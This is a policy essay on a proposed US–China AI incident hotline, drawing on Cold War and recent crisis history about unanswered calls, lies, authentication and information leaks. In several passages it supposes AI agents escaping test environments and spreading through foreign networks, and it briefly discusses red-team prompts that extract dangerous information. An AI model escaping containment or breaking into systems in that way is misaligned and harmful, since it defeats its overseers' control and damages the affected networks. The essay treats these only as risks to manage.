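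The argument that a hotline would embolden Washington also depends on Washington expecting Beijing to answer. In the first example, the patrol becomes worth flying only if Washington thinks the hotline has a better than even chance of working. Beijing has so rarely answered in a crisis that an American planner shouldn't be that confident. So a skeptic who says Beijing won't pick up can't easily also argue that the hotline will embolden Washington, unless American officials overestimate the chance of an answer.

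A hotline could also encourage Beijing to push harder in disputes that fall short of war. Stokes and Cooper start from Schelling's idea that a threat can work by leaving something to chance, because each side holds back when a confrontation might get out of control. A hotline that makes this less likely could give Beijing less reason to hold back. They therefore want Washington to favor arrangements that would restrain China, including ones that cover its weaker neighbors.

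All of this is theory, and none of the sources (Stokes and Cooper, Jamestown Foundation, or Freeman and McFarland) gives a case in which a hotline led a government to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Tang Jiaxuan, China's foreign minister in 2001, wrote in his memoirs that American surveillance flights became more frequent from the second half of 2000, two years after the presidential link opened. But Jiang had already refused Clinton's call by then, so the Americans had little reason to rely on the link. According to Blair, they paused the flights for a couple of months after the collision and then planned to resume them with fighter jets nearby. They seem to have relied on armed escorts for protection rather than on better communications.

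A proper test would compare how often each side flew, sailed or tested weapons before and after a line opened, and allow for other changes in the relationship. It would also distinguish lines the other side answered from lines it ignored.

With AI, the closest equivalent to a patrol might be a military cyber agent that hunts intruders outside its own country's networks and has a 2% chance of breaking into a Chinese system by mistake. The argument is weaker for companies. Suppose a crisis would do 60 units of harm to a company's country, and the company expected to bear only 5 of them. At the same 2% risk, its expected loss would be 0.1, so it would release an agent worth 1 to it whether or not a hotline existed. The danger is that companies don't bear most of the harm, which is true even without a hotline. A hotline could still make things worse if it made governments slower to regulate companies.

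One way to reduce moral hazard is to make the side that causes an accident pay for it. If the hotline cut the harm from a crisis from 60 to 40 but Washington also owed China 12 in compensation, the first patrol would again not be worth flying. The United States paid to rebuild China's embassy in Belgrade. Few governments would promise in advance to pay for AI accidents. But a rule that explaining an incident doesn't settle who owes what would answer part of Beijing's complaint.

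### Does silence mean that Beijing is calm?

The Jamestown Foundation has a more reassuring explanation for the unanswered calls, which is that Beijing's leaders respond when they are worried and don't when they see no immediate danger of escalation. If so, Washington could learn something useful from an unanswered call.

The 2020 call fits this well. Track 2 contacts had already reported Beijing's fears, so the evidence for them isn't just that Beijing answered. In 2023, by contrast, the United States had shot down a balloon over its own territory, which was unlikely to lead to war. Wilder's account of 2001 also fits, since he took Jiang's departure for Latin America on the fourth day as a sign that Jiang didn't want a crisis.

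If this reading is right, Washington could learn a lot from an unanswered call. Suppose that Beijing fears escalation in 20% of crises, and that it answers 80% of the time when it is afraid and 10% of the time when it isn't. An unanswered call should then lower Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing is afraid from 20% to about 5%. If Beijing answered only half the time when it was afraid, perhaps because it wanted to look tough, the estimate would fall only to about 12%.

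The Pelosi visit is the obvious problem for this theory. American officials later compared it to watching two trains on a collision path, yet neither Austin nor Milley could get through to Beijing. Perhaps Chinese leaders thought they had the situation under control, but that explanation could be given after the fact for any unanswered call.

The theory also conflicts with Wang Xue's explanation. If everyone understood that silence meant calm, it would reassure Washington rather than pressure it. The silence in 2001 didn't reassure anyone. Around the fifth day, the White House called Wilder to ask whether he was still sure that diplomacy would work, and officials were privately wondering whether they had a hostage situation.

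Grievance would explain most of the cases about as well as fear does. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, Beijing considered itself the injured party, and accepting a call might have looked like accepting the American version of events. In 2020, Milley was offering something Beijing wanted, and neither side had to admit fault. The 2016 drone seizure doesn't fit, since China had taken American property. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right, but if grievance is the main reason for silence, China would be least likely to answer after an American AI system had harmed it, which is when Washington would most want to explain.

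### A text line that confirms receipt

Freeman and McFarland favor Ruhl's idea of a text line on which the receiver can confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. An official could send the confirmation without improvising or committing the government to anything, while the leaders considered their answer. A text line would also be easier to protect from damage in a war.

The greatest advantage of a written message over a call may be that the recipient doesn't have to agree to talk before receiving it. When Austin asked for a call in 2023, he could not explain anything unless Wei accepted, and Wei refused. A written message would have put Austin's explanation in front of Chinese officials anyway.

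Confirmation of receipt would have helped in 2001 too. The EP-3's pilot sent a distress call before landing, but the Americans never established whether the Chinese base had heard it, and China accused him of landing without permission. In the letter that ended the standoff, the United States said "sorry" twice, once for the Chinese pilot's death and once because China had evidently not received the distress call, though it insisted that the letter wasn't an apology.

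But a receipt has limited value. In 2016, the Chinese ship acknowledged the American messages and still kept the drone. The staff who told Sedney's colleagues that they would check with their leaders also confirmed receipt without giving a reply, which didn't help the Americans much.

The designers would also have to choose whether a person or a machine sends the receipt. A receipt from a duty officer shows that someone has seen the message, but Beijing could order the officer to stay silent to show anger. An automatic receipt is much harder to withhold for political reasons, but it shows only that the message reached a computer. A sensible line might use both, with an automatic receipt first and then a standard message from the duty officer saying that the leadership has been informed.

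How useful a receipt is depends on what the sender wants. Instructions for removing a runaway AI agent from Chinese servers would be useful even if nobody in Beijing replied, but a proposal that both sides stop their countermeasures at noon would need an answer. Americans would also have to avoid inferring too much from a receipt, because of the separate worry that Beijing might exploit their reliance on a line to stall.

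### Which reasons would apply to an AI incident

A new AI line could avoid some of these problems by design. It wouldn't have to run through the defense minister, and the two governments could set a response time much shorter than 48 hours. The other reasons for silence are harder to remove:

| Reason for silence | Would it apply to an AI incident? |
|---|---|
| Officials must wait for the leadership | Yes, in civilian agencies as well |
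| Reports from below conflict | Yes, and companies may hold most of the facts |
| Silence shows resolve | Yes if an American system has harmed China, much less if a model threatens both countries |
| A line emboldens the United States | Partly, since both countries develop risky systems |
| Openness would reveal capabilities | Yes, if the message has to describe an advanced model |

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies, which may make sense for routine messages, but the Foreign Ministry, one of the Chinese hosts they suggest for an AI line, kept Prueher waiting in 2001. Moriarty thought the Chinese diplomats at one meeting looked shocked by Prueher's account of the collision, as if their own military had misled them. An official who has to rely on a company's account of an AI incident could be misled in the same way.

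The seatbelt argument should carry less weight for AI. American planes patrol near China's coast far more often than Chinese planes patrol near America's, so a hotline that makes patrols safer mostly benefits Washington. But AI systems can escape or malfunction in either country. A Chinese developer could cause an incident that Beijing urgently needed to explain, which would give China its own reasons to want a hotline.

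Satellite collisions offer an encouraging comparison because they threaten both countries. Until about 2014, an American warning of a possible collision went from the military's space operations center through the Pentagon, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing before reaching a Chinese contact. In 2015, the two governments announced a direct link between the center and a technical institute in Beijing, as Stokes and Cooper describe. A similar line for AI could let specialists exchange technical warnings without asking their leaders to say who was to blame.

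Chinese leaders would still have to authorize those specialists in advance to acknowledge a warning and ask questions about it. Otherwise, an engineer in Beijing who received instructions for stopping a runaway agent might have to wait for the leadership's approval before asking the Americans how to carry them out.

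## Cases of false reassurance, stalling and leaked information

Some skeptics worry less that a rival won't answer the hotline than that it might misuse it. The rival could lie to delay a response, keep the other side waiting during an attack, or study honest notices for weaknesses. Governments have lied to each other in private about military crises, but those lies are evidence against hotlines only if the receiver believed them and would have been harder to fool through another channel.

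### Soviet assurances in 1962

In the summer and fall of 1962, before there was a hotline, the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba while its officials told Washington that the island was getting only defensive weapons. In early September, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, that there were no long-range missiles in Cuba and would be none. The Soviet news agency TASS published a similar statement. Khrushchev also sent word that nothing would disturb relations before the American elections in November. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet embassy official who often carried messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedys, passed on more reassurances in private.

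The president seems to have believed much of this. On October 23, the day after he told the public about the missiles, his brother Robert met Dobrynin, and both men wrote accounts of the talk. Robert Kennedy wrote in *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962) that the president had relied on these assurances, and on the intelligence he had then, when he told Americans there was no need for a blockade. Dobrynin reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962) that Robert Kennedy said the president had "staked on that card his own political fate".

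Robert Kennedy had come to complain of Soviet duplicity, so he may have exaggerated his brother's trust. He told Dobrynin that he had come on his own initiative, but he began his memorandum to the president by saying he had made the points "as you suggested". Dobrynin found the visit strange and suspected him of trying to justify the president's decisions.

The administration had also kept looking for missiles. On October 5, CIA director John McCone predicted that the Soviet buildup would end with medium-range missiles in Cuba, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy doubted that Moscow would do anything so brazen. The president approved a U-2 spy flight, which photographed the missile sites on October 14. When Dobrynin later passed on Cuban complaints about such flights, Robert Kennedy replied that without them "we would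 still be believing what Khrushchev had said", according to his record in the National Security Archive.

The private channels probably made the lie somewhat more effective. In Dobrynin's account, Robert Kennedy said the president had particularly trusted Khrushchev's own statements and had been greatly impressed by the promise about the elections. When Khrushchev had earlier asked privately for American troops to leave Thailand, the president began withdrawing them within 24 hours. But Khrushchev's government also told much the same lie through a news agency, and Bundy's doubts seem to have come from his general view that the Soviets were cautious.

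Dobrynin may not have known that he was passing on a lie. Even on October 23, he said that as far as he knew there were no missiles in Cuba, and Robert Kennedy took this as a sign that Moscow had not told its own ambassador about them. An AI hotline could have the same problem. An American engineer might have good reason to trust a Chinese colleague after years of exchanging test messages, but the colleague can't warn anyone about an attack that his superiors have hidden from him.

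The Kennedys stopped using Bolshakov because of the lie, according to an editor's note to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962). When Dobrynin asked why the president hadn't raised the missiles through a confidential channel, Robert Kennedy answered that there was no point when the Soviet foreign minister was saying the same false things in person.

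But the two governments soon relied on another private promise. About a week after that visit, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the missiles in Cuba had brought suspicion "even into confidential channels of contact", according to a record in the National Security Archive. In the same conversation, he asked Moscow to accept an unwritten promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. He handed back a Soviet letter that put the deal in writing, because it could ruin his career if it came out. The United States removed the missiles from Turkey the following year.

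The president also deceived Moscow. On October 18, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told him in the White House that Soviet specialists were training Cubans only in defensive weapons. The president had known about the missiles for two days, but according to the JFK Library's *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (1962), he replied that the American position was still based on the facts as Gromyko had described them.

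Gromyko was deceived, and reported home in his *Telegram from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko to the CC CPSU* (1962) that Washington considered everything in Cuba defensive. The president had learned from Gromyko's denial that Moscow didn't know about the photographs, and he used the next few days to choose between a blockade and an invasion. A receiver who already knows the truth can learn from a lie and take advantage of the liar's belief that it worked.

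### Brezhnev's reply to Carter in 1979

In 1979, a Soviet leader gave a misleading explanation over the hotline. The Soviet leadership had voted on December 12 to intervene in Afghanistan, according to the introduction to Andropov and Gromyko's *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan* (1979). Soviet troops entered the country on December 25. Two days later, they stormed the palace, killed the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, and replaced him with Babrak Karmal. That day, Moscow told the American ambassador that the Afghan leadership had asked for the troops.

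Carter had rejected this story before Brezhnev repeated it to him. In his hotline message of December 28, Carter (1979) wrote that the troops had overthrown the government that had supposedly invited them. He didn't expect the message to reverse the invasion. According to the State Department, shortly before sending it he told the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that the United States couldn't dislodge the Soviets but could encourage other countries to condemn them.

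Brezhnev answered the next day. In his reply, which is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979), he claimed that the Afghan government had been asking for troops for almost two years, most recently on December 26. He also promised to withdraw them all as soon as the reasons for the request had gone, but the last Soviet troops didn't leave until 1989.

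Part of Brezhnev's reply was true, since Afghan leaders had asked for Soviet troops several times. He left out that Soviet soldiers had just killed the head of the government that had asked for them. A notice about an AI incident could mislead in the same way. A government could truthfully report that an agent had escaped through a software fault but leave out that officials had trained it to break into foreign networks. The receiver could confirm the fault and still draw the wrong conclusion.

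Carter did not believe the reply. He publicly accused Brezhnev of lying and canceled contracts for 17 million tons of grain, according to *My Opinion of the Russians Has Changed Most Drastically* (1980), a press article in the CIA's files. Sending the false explanation over the hotline therefore did not make it detectably more convincing. It is harder to say whether lying on the hotline hurt Brezhnev, because Carter was mainly punishing the invasion. Soviet leaders were willing to risk their whole relationship with Washington over Afghanistan, so they were unlikely to worry about their reputation on the hotline.

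Carter also leaked his exchange with Brezhnev almost at once. He made his views known at a White House lunch for reporters, and on December 29 UPI (1979) published the main demand of his message and reported that Brezhnev had replied. Carter wanted to rally other countries, so publicity suited him. A government that reports an embarrassing AI incident has to consider that its partner may make the notice public too.

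### Russian denials in 2022

Russian officials repeatedly denied in early 2022 planning to invade Ukraine. On February 15, Russia's defense ministry announced that some units near the border were returning to their bases. On February 20, four days before Russia invaded, its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said on American television that there were no plans for an invasion.

Biden and Putin had spoken by phone on February 12, so lack of contact was not the problem. Washington also did not believe the denials. Biden said the United States had not verified the withdrawal, and American officials soon reported that Russia had instead added as many as 7,000 troops. By February 18, Biden was saying publicly that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade.

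Some European governments were slower to expect a full invasion, but Russian assurances seem to have been only a small part of the reason. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterward that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. Bundy had reasoned similarly in 1962. A false reassurance may do most harm when it agrees with what the receiver already thinks, and Moscow could offer one without a hotline by denying its plans on television.

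These cases offer little evidence that a direct line makes lies more effective, though 1962 offers some evidence that private personal messages do. But three well-known lies can't show how often deception succeeds, because historians learn about the lies that somebody exposed. A false assurance about a small incident might never come to light.

Washington also had its own evidence in all three cases, but a government may have less in an AI incident. Satellites can photograph missiles and tanks, but they can't show whether a laboratory has shut down a model or whether copies are still running elsewhere. If Beijing said that an agent had stopped attacking an American bank, the bank could check its own systems, but Washington might have no way to confirm a claim that every copy had been deleted. Washington should thank Beijing for such an assurance but keep the bank's defenses up.

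### Keeping the other side waiting

A rival could also misuse the line by not answering it. In a Washington Times article (2020), James Fanell, a retired Navy captain and former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, warned that China might make the United States dependent on a hotline and then fail to answer in a crisis. Other analysts in the article thought that Washington could waste minutes trying to reach Chinese commanders who did not intend to respond. Beijing has often left calls unanswered, but Fanell worried that it might plan the silence as part of an attack.

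The plan works only if American commanders hold back while they wait. They would probably try to contact Beijing even without a hotline, and that could take longer. During the 2009 confrontation over an American surveillance ship, the US command in the Pacific had to go through the embassy in Beijing and then the Chinese foreign ministry to reach the Chinese military. Beijing's record should also make American officers less likely to depend on an answer.

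A rival that wanted to stall would probably do better to answer the hotline than ignore it. Suppose an AI agent from state A has taken over 100 computers in state B, and the number doubles every half hour. A's duty officer says engineers are investigating and asks for three hours before B does anything drastic. If B agrees, the agent will have 6,400 computers by the end of the wait, compared with 200 if B agrees to wait only 30 minutes.

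B can reduce the danger by isolating infected machines while it talks, and by limiting how long it will wait before disconnecting a whole network. It has to set this limit before a crisis, because officials who have already waited half an hour will be tempted to give the other side ten more minutes. A firm limit will sometimes cause an unnecessary shutdown when the other side's request for time was honest. That might disrupt a bank for an afternoon, but it could be dangerous for a power grid, so the limit should vary with the system.

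Khrushchev's promise of calm before the 1962 elections is the closest older case to this kind of stalling. It encouraged Washington to put off a confrontation while Soviet crews were still preparing the missile sites. The Soviets gained weeks this way, while a state that lets a hotline call ring gains only minutes.

Patricia Kim, then an analyst at the US Institute of Peace, argued in the same article that states most need working crisis mechanisms when their relations are bad. This doesn't really answer Fanell's doubt that the mechanism would work at such a time, but it does show the drawback if Washington responded to his advice by building no line at all.

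### Proving who sent a message

Michael O'Hanlon, a defense scholar at the Brookings Institution, raised a different problem in that article. He said reassuring talk on a call wouldn't necessarily resolve a crisis because of "hacking, spoofing and soon deep fakes". Spoofing makes a message or call appear to come from someone else, and a deepfake is an AI-generated imitation of a real person's voice or face. O'Hanlon's objection covers both an impostor on the line and a genuine caller who is lying.

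Impostors sometimes get through on ordinary channels. In March 2022, a hoaxer posing as Ukraine's prime minister reached Ben Wallace, the British defense secretary, by video call. Imitating a voice has become much easier since then, but a dedicated line can use a stronger test of identity than how the caller sounds.

The usual method is a digital signature. Officials in A create two linked keys, keep one secret and give the other to B in person, well before any crisis. When A sends a notice, its computer reduces the text to a short fingerprint and uses the secret key to turn it into a signature. B's computer uses the other key to check that the signature matches the text. The check fails if someone changes a single word on the way, and an impostor without the secret key can't produce a signature that passes.

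Each message needs a time and a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine "we are standing down" and send it again a year later. For a voice or video call, the machines at each end can check each other's keys when they connect and then protect the whole call against tampering. A person, or a runaway AI agent that is good at breaking into computers, could still steal the secret key. The key therefore belongs in a device that has no internet connection and needs two officers to operate it.

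Attachments are a further risk because a hostile sender could hide malicious code in them. Elmgren and Koh want the line to carry technical facts, and the most useful message after an escape might be a file that helps the receiver find the agent. B can open files on an isolated computer and write its own search tool from the sender's description of the agent, which is slower but much safer than running a program a rival sent.

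Authentication proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. Brezhnev's 1979 reply would have passed any test of authenticity, because the Soviet leadership had approved the text and ordered staff to send it over the direct link. In 1962, Dobrynin was the real ambassador and accurately conveyed what his government wanted Washington to hear. A deepfake detector would not have helped in either case.

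Authentication can still make lying riskier, because A can't easily disown a signed message. After exposing the lie, B could show the message to allies, and anyone with A's public key could confirm who had signed it. If both governments instead used a shared secret key to attach a code to each message, B would still know that A had sent the message but couldn't prove it to anyone else, because B could have produced the same code.

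Messages that outsiders can verify are better at deterring lies, but governments may be more willing to admit embarrassing facts in messages authenticated with a shared key. Robert Kennedy's refusal to keep a letter shows how strongly an official may want to avoid a lasting record. The governments could sign formal incident notices and use a shared key for informal discussion of them.

### What an honest notice gives away

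An honest notice has the opposite risk, because it may tell a rival too much. Blumenthal's concern was mainly theft of intellectual property, but an AI incident notice could reveal several other things:

- **What the model can do.** A warning that an agent broke out of a secure test environment and took over a cloud provider's servers also tells a rival that such an agent exists.
- **An unpatched weakness.** If the agent got in through a software flaw that engineers haven't fixed, a description of the flaw could help an attacker use it elsewhere.
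- **How officials detected the incident.** If they noticed unusual network traffic, a rival would know to disguise the traffic next time.
- **How fast the state responds.** The times of the notice, the replies and the shutdowns could show how long an intruder has before anyone cuts it off.

Both of Ruhl's scenarios in Lawfare carry this risk. To explain the stray drone in the South China Sea, the US military would have to admit that its link to the swarm could fail. If China warned Washington about the runaway system in a third country, the Americans would wonder how China knew. President Kennedy had a similar reason for keeping quiet with Gromyko, since confronting him would have revealed what the Americans knew before they had decided what to do.

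A rival could also use the line to gather information by reporting a minor or invented incident, then watching how long the other side takes to reply and which networks it disconnects. Governments can limit this by having a machine acknowledge every message after the same short delay, and by not reporting back on their own defensive measures. However, they can't easily hide that they have disconnected a public website.

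How much a notice reveals also depends on what the receiver already knows. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, the bank's engineers could study the attack in their own records, so Washington would reveal fairly little by confirming the method. A warning about an agent that hasn't yet left its laboratory would reveal much more to the rival, but it could also prevent the most harm.

### The list of protected sites in Syria

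The United Nations shared sensitive information with a hostile party during the Syrian civil war, with painful results. From 2014, its humanitarian office, OCHA, ran a "deconfliction" system that sent military forces the locations of hospitals, schools and aid sites so that they could avoid hitting them. Aid organizations chose whether to take part. OCHA gave the coordinates to contacts in Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition. It didn't send them directly to the Syrian government, but expected Russia, Syria's ally, to pass them on.

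Attackers then hit several of the sites. A New York Times investigation, republished by SBS as *12 Hours. Four Syrian hospitals bombed. Evidence reveals one culprit*, examined the bombing of four hospitals on the list within 12 hours on May 5 and 6, 2019. Reporters matched witness accounts and plane spotters' logs to recordings of Russian pilots. In one recording, a ground controller read out the exact coordinates of the Nabad al Hayat hospital at 2:32 p.m. Eight minutes later, the pilot confirmed that he had released his weapons. The staff had left three days earlier after warnings of an attack.

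Syrian health workers came to believe that Russia was using the list to choose targets. Their suspicion is understandable, especially because the Nabad al Hayat hospital had recently moved underground on farmland to escape air strikes. But Russia could also have found the hospital through informants or surveillance, and local journalists expected the strike and had cameras ready.

The overall numbers don't show whether attackers used the list to choose targets. Between late April and mid-September 2019, attackers hit 54 hospitals and clinics in opposition territory in the northwest, of which at least seven, or about 13%, were on the list. If 13% of all hospitals and clinics there were listed, attackers who ignored the list would have produced the same result. If only 5% were, being listed would appear to have raised the risk of attack. To test properly whether the list guided attacks, researchers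 would need to know how many sites were on it and compare them with similar sites that weren't.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a board of inquiry in August 2019. In April 2020, he sent the Security Council a summary of its 185-page report, as UN News (2020) reported. The board examined seven attacks, none of them among the four that The New York Times had traced. According to The Moscow Times' *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia for Syria Hospital Attacks* (2020), the board found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies were responsible for four of the seven, but didn't name Russia. It also thought that opposition forces had probably carried out an attack on a Palestinian refugee camp.

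Hamza, in *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, reprints much of the summary, which gives details that bear on the fear of leaks. OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for three of the damaged sites:

| Site | OCHA sent coordinates to Russia | Date of attack | Board's view of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafr Nabutha health center | March 2018 | May 7, 2019 | Plausibly the Syrian government and its allies |
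| Ariha child-protection center | September 2018 | July 28, 2019 | Highly probably the Syrian government or its allies |
| Rakaya health center | January 2019 | May 3, 2019 | Highly probably the Syrian government |

The gaps of four to fourteen months suggest that the arrival of the coordinates didn't set off the attacks, which followed a Syrian offensive that began in late April 2019. But the attackers could have kept the coordinates until they needed them. The board couldn't establish whether the Syrian government had received them. By contrast, OCHA had sent the refugee camp's location only to Turkey and the coalition, and the board found no sign that opposition groups had it.

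The inquiry showed that giving the other side accurate locations failed to protect these sites, but it didn't show that the attackers used the list to target them. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* criticized the board for overlooking the UN's own part in what happened.

The Syrian case is a serious warning about sharing a weakness with someone who might want to exploit it, but its conditions were worse than those of most AI incidents are likely to be. Russia was fighting on Syria's side, while Washington and Beijing are at peace. A hospital can't easily move, so its coordinates stay useful to an attacker for years, whereas engineers can often fix a software flaw within days. An AI notice would be most like the Syrian list if it described a flaw that is slow to repair, such as one in old equipment that runs a power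 grid.

The UN also had little control over where the information went next. A Chinese agency that received an American notice could pass it to Russia, just as OCHA expected Russia to pass its list to Syria. An agreement could forbid this, but the United States might never find out about a breach. It is safer to assume that anything sent over the line may reach China's military and its partners.

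The board still recommended that OCHA notify all the parties, including the Syrian government, and consistently ask them to confirm receipt, though aid organizations could ask OCHA to withhold a location from a particular party for security reasons. Confirmation makes it harder for an attacker to claim ignorance, but this deters only attackers who expect consequences, and Russia could veto action by the Security Council.

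### Limits on sharing

A government can protect itself by saying little at first and more later. European Union law already uses this approach for serious cyber incidents. Under a 2022 directive, companies in important sectors send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month. An AI hotline would need to move faster, perhaps like this:

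| When | What the sender shares | What it can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Within the first hour | That an agent has escaped, which networks may be in danger and whom to contact | The name of the model, the flaw and how officials found out |
| As soon as engineers have them | Network addresses and file traces that help the receiver find the agent | The agent's full abilities and how it works |
| After a fix is available | The flaw and how to close it | Detection methods and details of the model's training |

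Waiting until a flaw is fixed before disclosing it would remove much of the danger of revealing it. The sender would have to make an exception if the agent were already using the flaw against the receiver, because waiting would leave the receiver exposed to protect everyone else. The sender could suggest a way to block the attack without explaining the flaw, though a skilled engineer might work out the flaw from the suggestion.

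A notice with few details is also less convincing, because Beijing has little to check until it receives the file traces in the second stage. Washington can share those traces without handing over the model.

In a May 2026 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer proposed limits for talks on testing AI models that would also suit a hotline. The two countries could discuss how to organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix it. But neither should reveal the prompts it uses to get sensitive information out of a model, or the specialized knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology, where that knowledge can help make medicines or weapons. He also wants the US government to consult AI developers so that it doesn't accidentally reveal trade secrets or national security information.

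Developers would be useful here because they know which details matter. But as Singer recognizes, they also have commercial reasons to call almost everything a secret. If every notice needed a company's approval, the agent might reach the other state before the first message did. Officials and companies could agree in advance on what the first message may contain, and leave longer arguments about disclosure for later messages.

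His limits would sometimes conflict with the purpose of a notice. Suppose an American AI laboratory discovers a prompt that makes several countries' models give instructions for producing a dangerous virus. Chinese developers could block the prompt more quickly if they saw it, but sharing it could also expose it to people in China who wanted to misuse it. The laboratory could instead describe the general type of attack and let Chinese testers look for the prompt themselves. This would take longer. The delay is probably acceptable if nobody else seems to have found the prompt, but much less so if it is already circulating online.

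Skeptics tend to overlook the information Washington would receive through a hotline. From a Chinese notice about an escaped agent, American officials would learn something about China's models, its security and how quickly it responds. The exchange might not be equal. If American laboratories were ahead, a typical American notice would reveal more, while a Chinese notice about a model whose weights anyone can download might reveal very little about its abilities. But American officials may know less about what goes on inside Chinese laboratories than Chinese officials learn from the American press. If so, even a brief notice from Beijing could be valuable.

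## Whether easy agreements displace harder ones

The substitution argument is that an AI hotline could take the place of a harder agreement, even if nobody ever used the line. Once two leaders had announced it, legislators and the press would move on, and the states would never adopt the limits or inspections that would have reduced the danger. The two states would be able to communicate about their AI systems, but the systems would be as dangerous as before.

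If a hotline displaced a harder agreement, the record should show that the agreement had a real chance of being signed and that work on it slowed after the hotline was announced. Ideally, minutes or memoirs would also quote officials saying that the hotline had made the harder agreement less urgent.

Even then, the hotline could be worth having. Suppose that a verified limit on dangerous AI training would be worth 100 to the two countries, and that a hotline is worth 8 with or without the limit:

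| Chance of the limit without a hotline | Chance with a hotline | Expected value without | Expected value with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 20 | 23 |
| 20% | 5% | 20 | 13 |
| 5% | 0% | 5 | 8 |

In the top row, the hotline makes the limit less likely, but the countries are still better off with it. In the bottom row, it eliminates any chance of the limit, and the countries are also better off because the limit was so unlikely anyway. The argument is therefore strongest when a harder agreement is close, and a skeptic needs to show that one was close.

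### Three Cold War pairs

Washington and Moscow three times agreed on better crisis communications and then signed something much harder within months:

| Easier agreement | Harder agreement | Time between signings | Talks on the harder one began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, June 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Under seven weeks | 1958 |
| Hotline upgrade and nuclear accident agreement, September 1971 | SALT I limits on missile launchers and missile defenses, May 1972 | Eight months | 1969 |
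| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, September 1987 | INF Treaty, December 1987 | Twelve weeks | 1981 |

By 1963, the test ban talks had been stuck for years over inspections. Washington wanted inspectors to visit seven suspicious sites a year, and Moscow offered three at most. Ten days before the two governments signed the hotline agreement, President Kennedy announced a new round of talks in Moscow. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors, and banned all others. They signed the treaty on August 5, more than three weeks before the hotline opened, so messages sent over it could not have helped the talks.

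The 1971 agreements came out of the SALT talks, where the delegations had set up technical groups to work on accidents and communications while the main negotiators continued to work on missile limits. There is little sign that the easier agreements relieved the pressure on Nixon and Brezhnev to limit missiles.

The 1987 case comes closest to showing that an easy agreement can help a harder one. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a pair of offices, one in each capital, that exchange notices about missiles and other military matters. The INF Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, required the two sides to send their data and inspection notices through the new centers, so within a few months the centers were part of how the treaty worked. Still, the negotiators could probably have found another way to send the notices, and few people would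 argue that the treaty depended on the centers.

These cases are strong evidence against the simplest version of the substitution claim, that leaders who get a hotline stop pursuing harder agreements. They are much weaker evidence that hotlines lead to treaties, because in all three cases the harder talks had begun first, and the same events could have produced both agreements. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaderships in 1962, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 changed Soviet policy on almost everything. When relations improve, governments will tend to finish the easiest agreement first simply because it leaves less to argue about.

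The list also leaves out cases that fit less well. In July 1984, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. The Soviets had walked out of the missile talks the previous winter, and no new arms limit followed for more than three years. The United States and China have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and a defense link since 2008, and neither has led to a binding arms limit. The phone links should not be blamed for that. Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, which alone would explain the lack of an agreement.

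### When a partial fix takes the pressure off

The best Cold War example of an easy agreement displacing a harder one is probably the partial test ban of 1963. Campaigners had wanted to end all nuclear testing, and much of their public support came from fear of fallout, including radioactive strontium in children's milk. The treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, and both the fallout and the protests declined. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after 1963. Governments didn't sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

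The partial ban plausibly displaced the full one, because it removed the part of the danger that parents could see and left the arms race going. But this isn't certain. The governments were still far apart on inspections, and the Senate might have rejected a treaty that allowed only three inspections a year.

An AI hotline wouldn't remove visible harm in the same way, but it could make some less visible. If Washington and Beijing settled incidents through confidential notices, voters might never hear about them. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, held in September 2026 after AI agents had broken into government systems and people inside the industry had called for a slower pace. Some of the pressure for that meeting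 depended on the public learning about the break-ins. The two governments could reduce this risk by publishing a yearly count of the notices they exchange, with a short description of each incident once it is safe to release.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2015, he and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking with the intent of giving its companies a commercial advantage. This sounded far more substantial than a phone line, because it banned a practice that was damaging American companies.

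Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Suppose American investigators trace the theft of a jet engine design to a hacker in the Chinese military. Beijing can deny that he did it. It can also say he was working for himself, so the government didn't knowingly support him, or that he wanted the design for the air force, so the aim wasn't commercial. To prove a violation, Washington would have to rule out all three explanations, probably by revealing how it had been watching the hacker.

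In the weeks before the visit, American officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets, but they withheld the sanctions after the pledge. This is about the closest the US–China record comes to an easy agreement replacing a harder measure, although the threat of sanctions may also have persuaded Xi to make the pledge. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer networks, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the summit.

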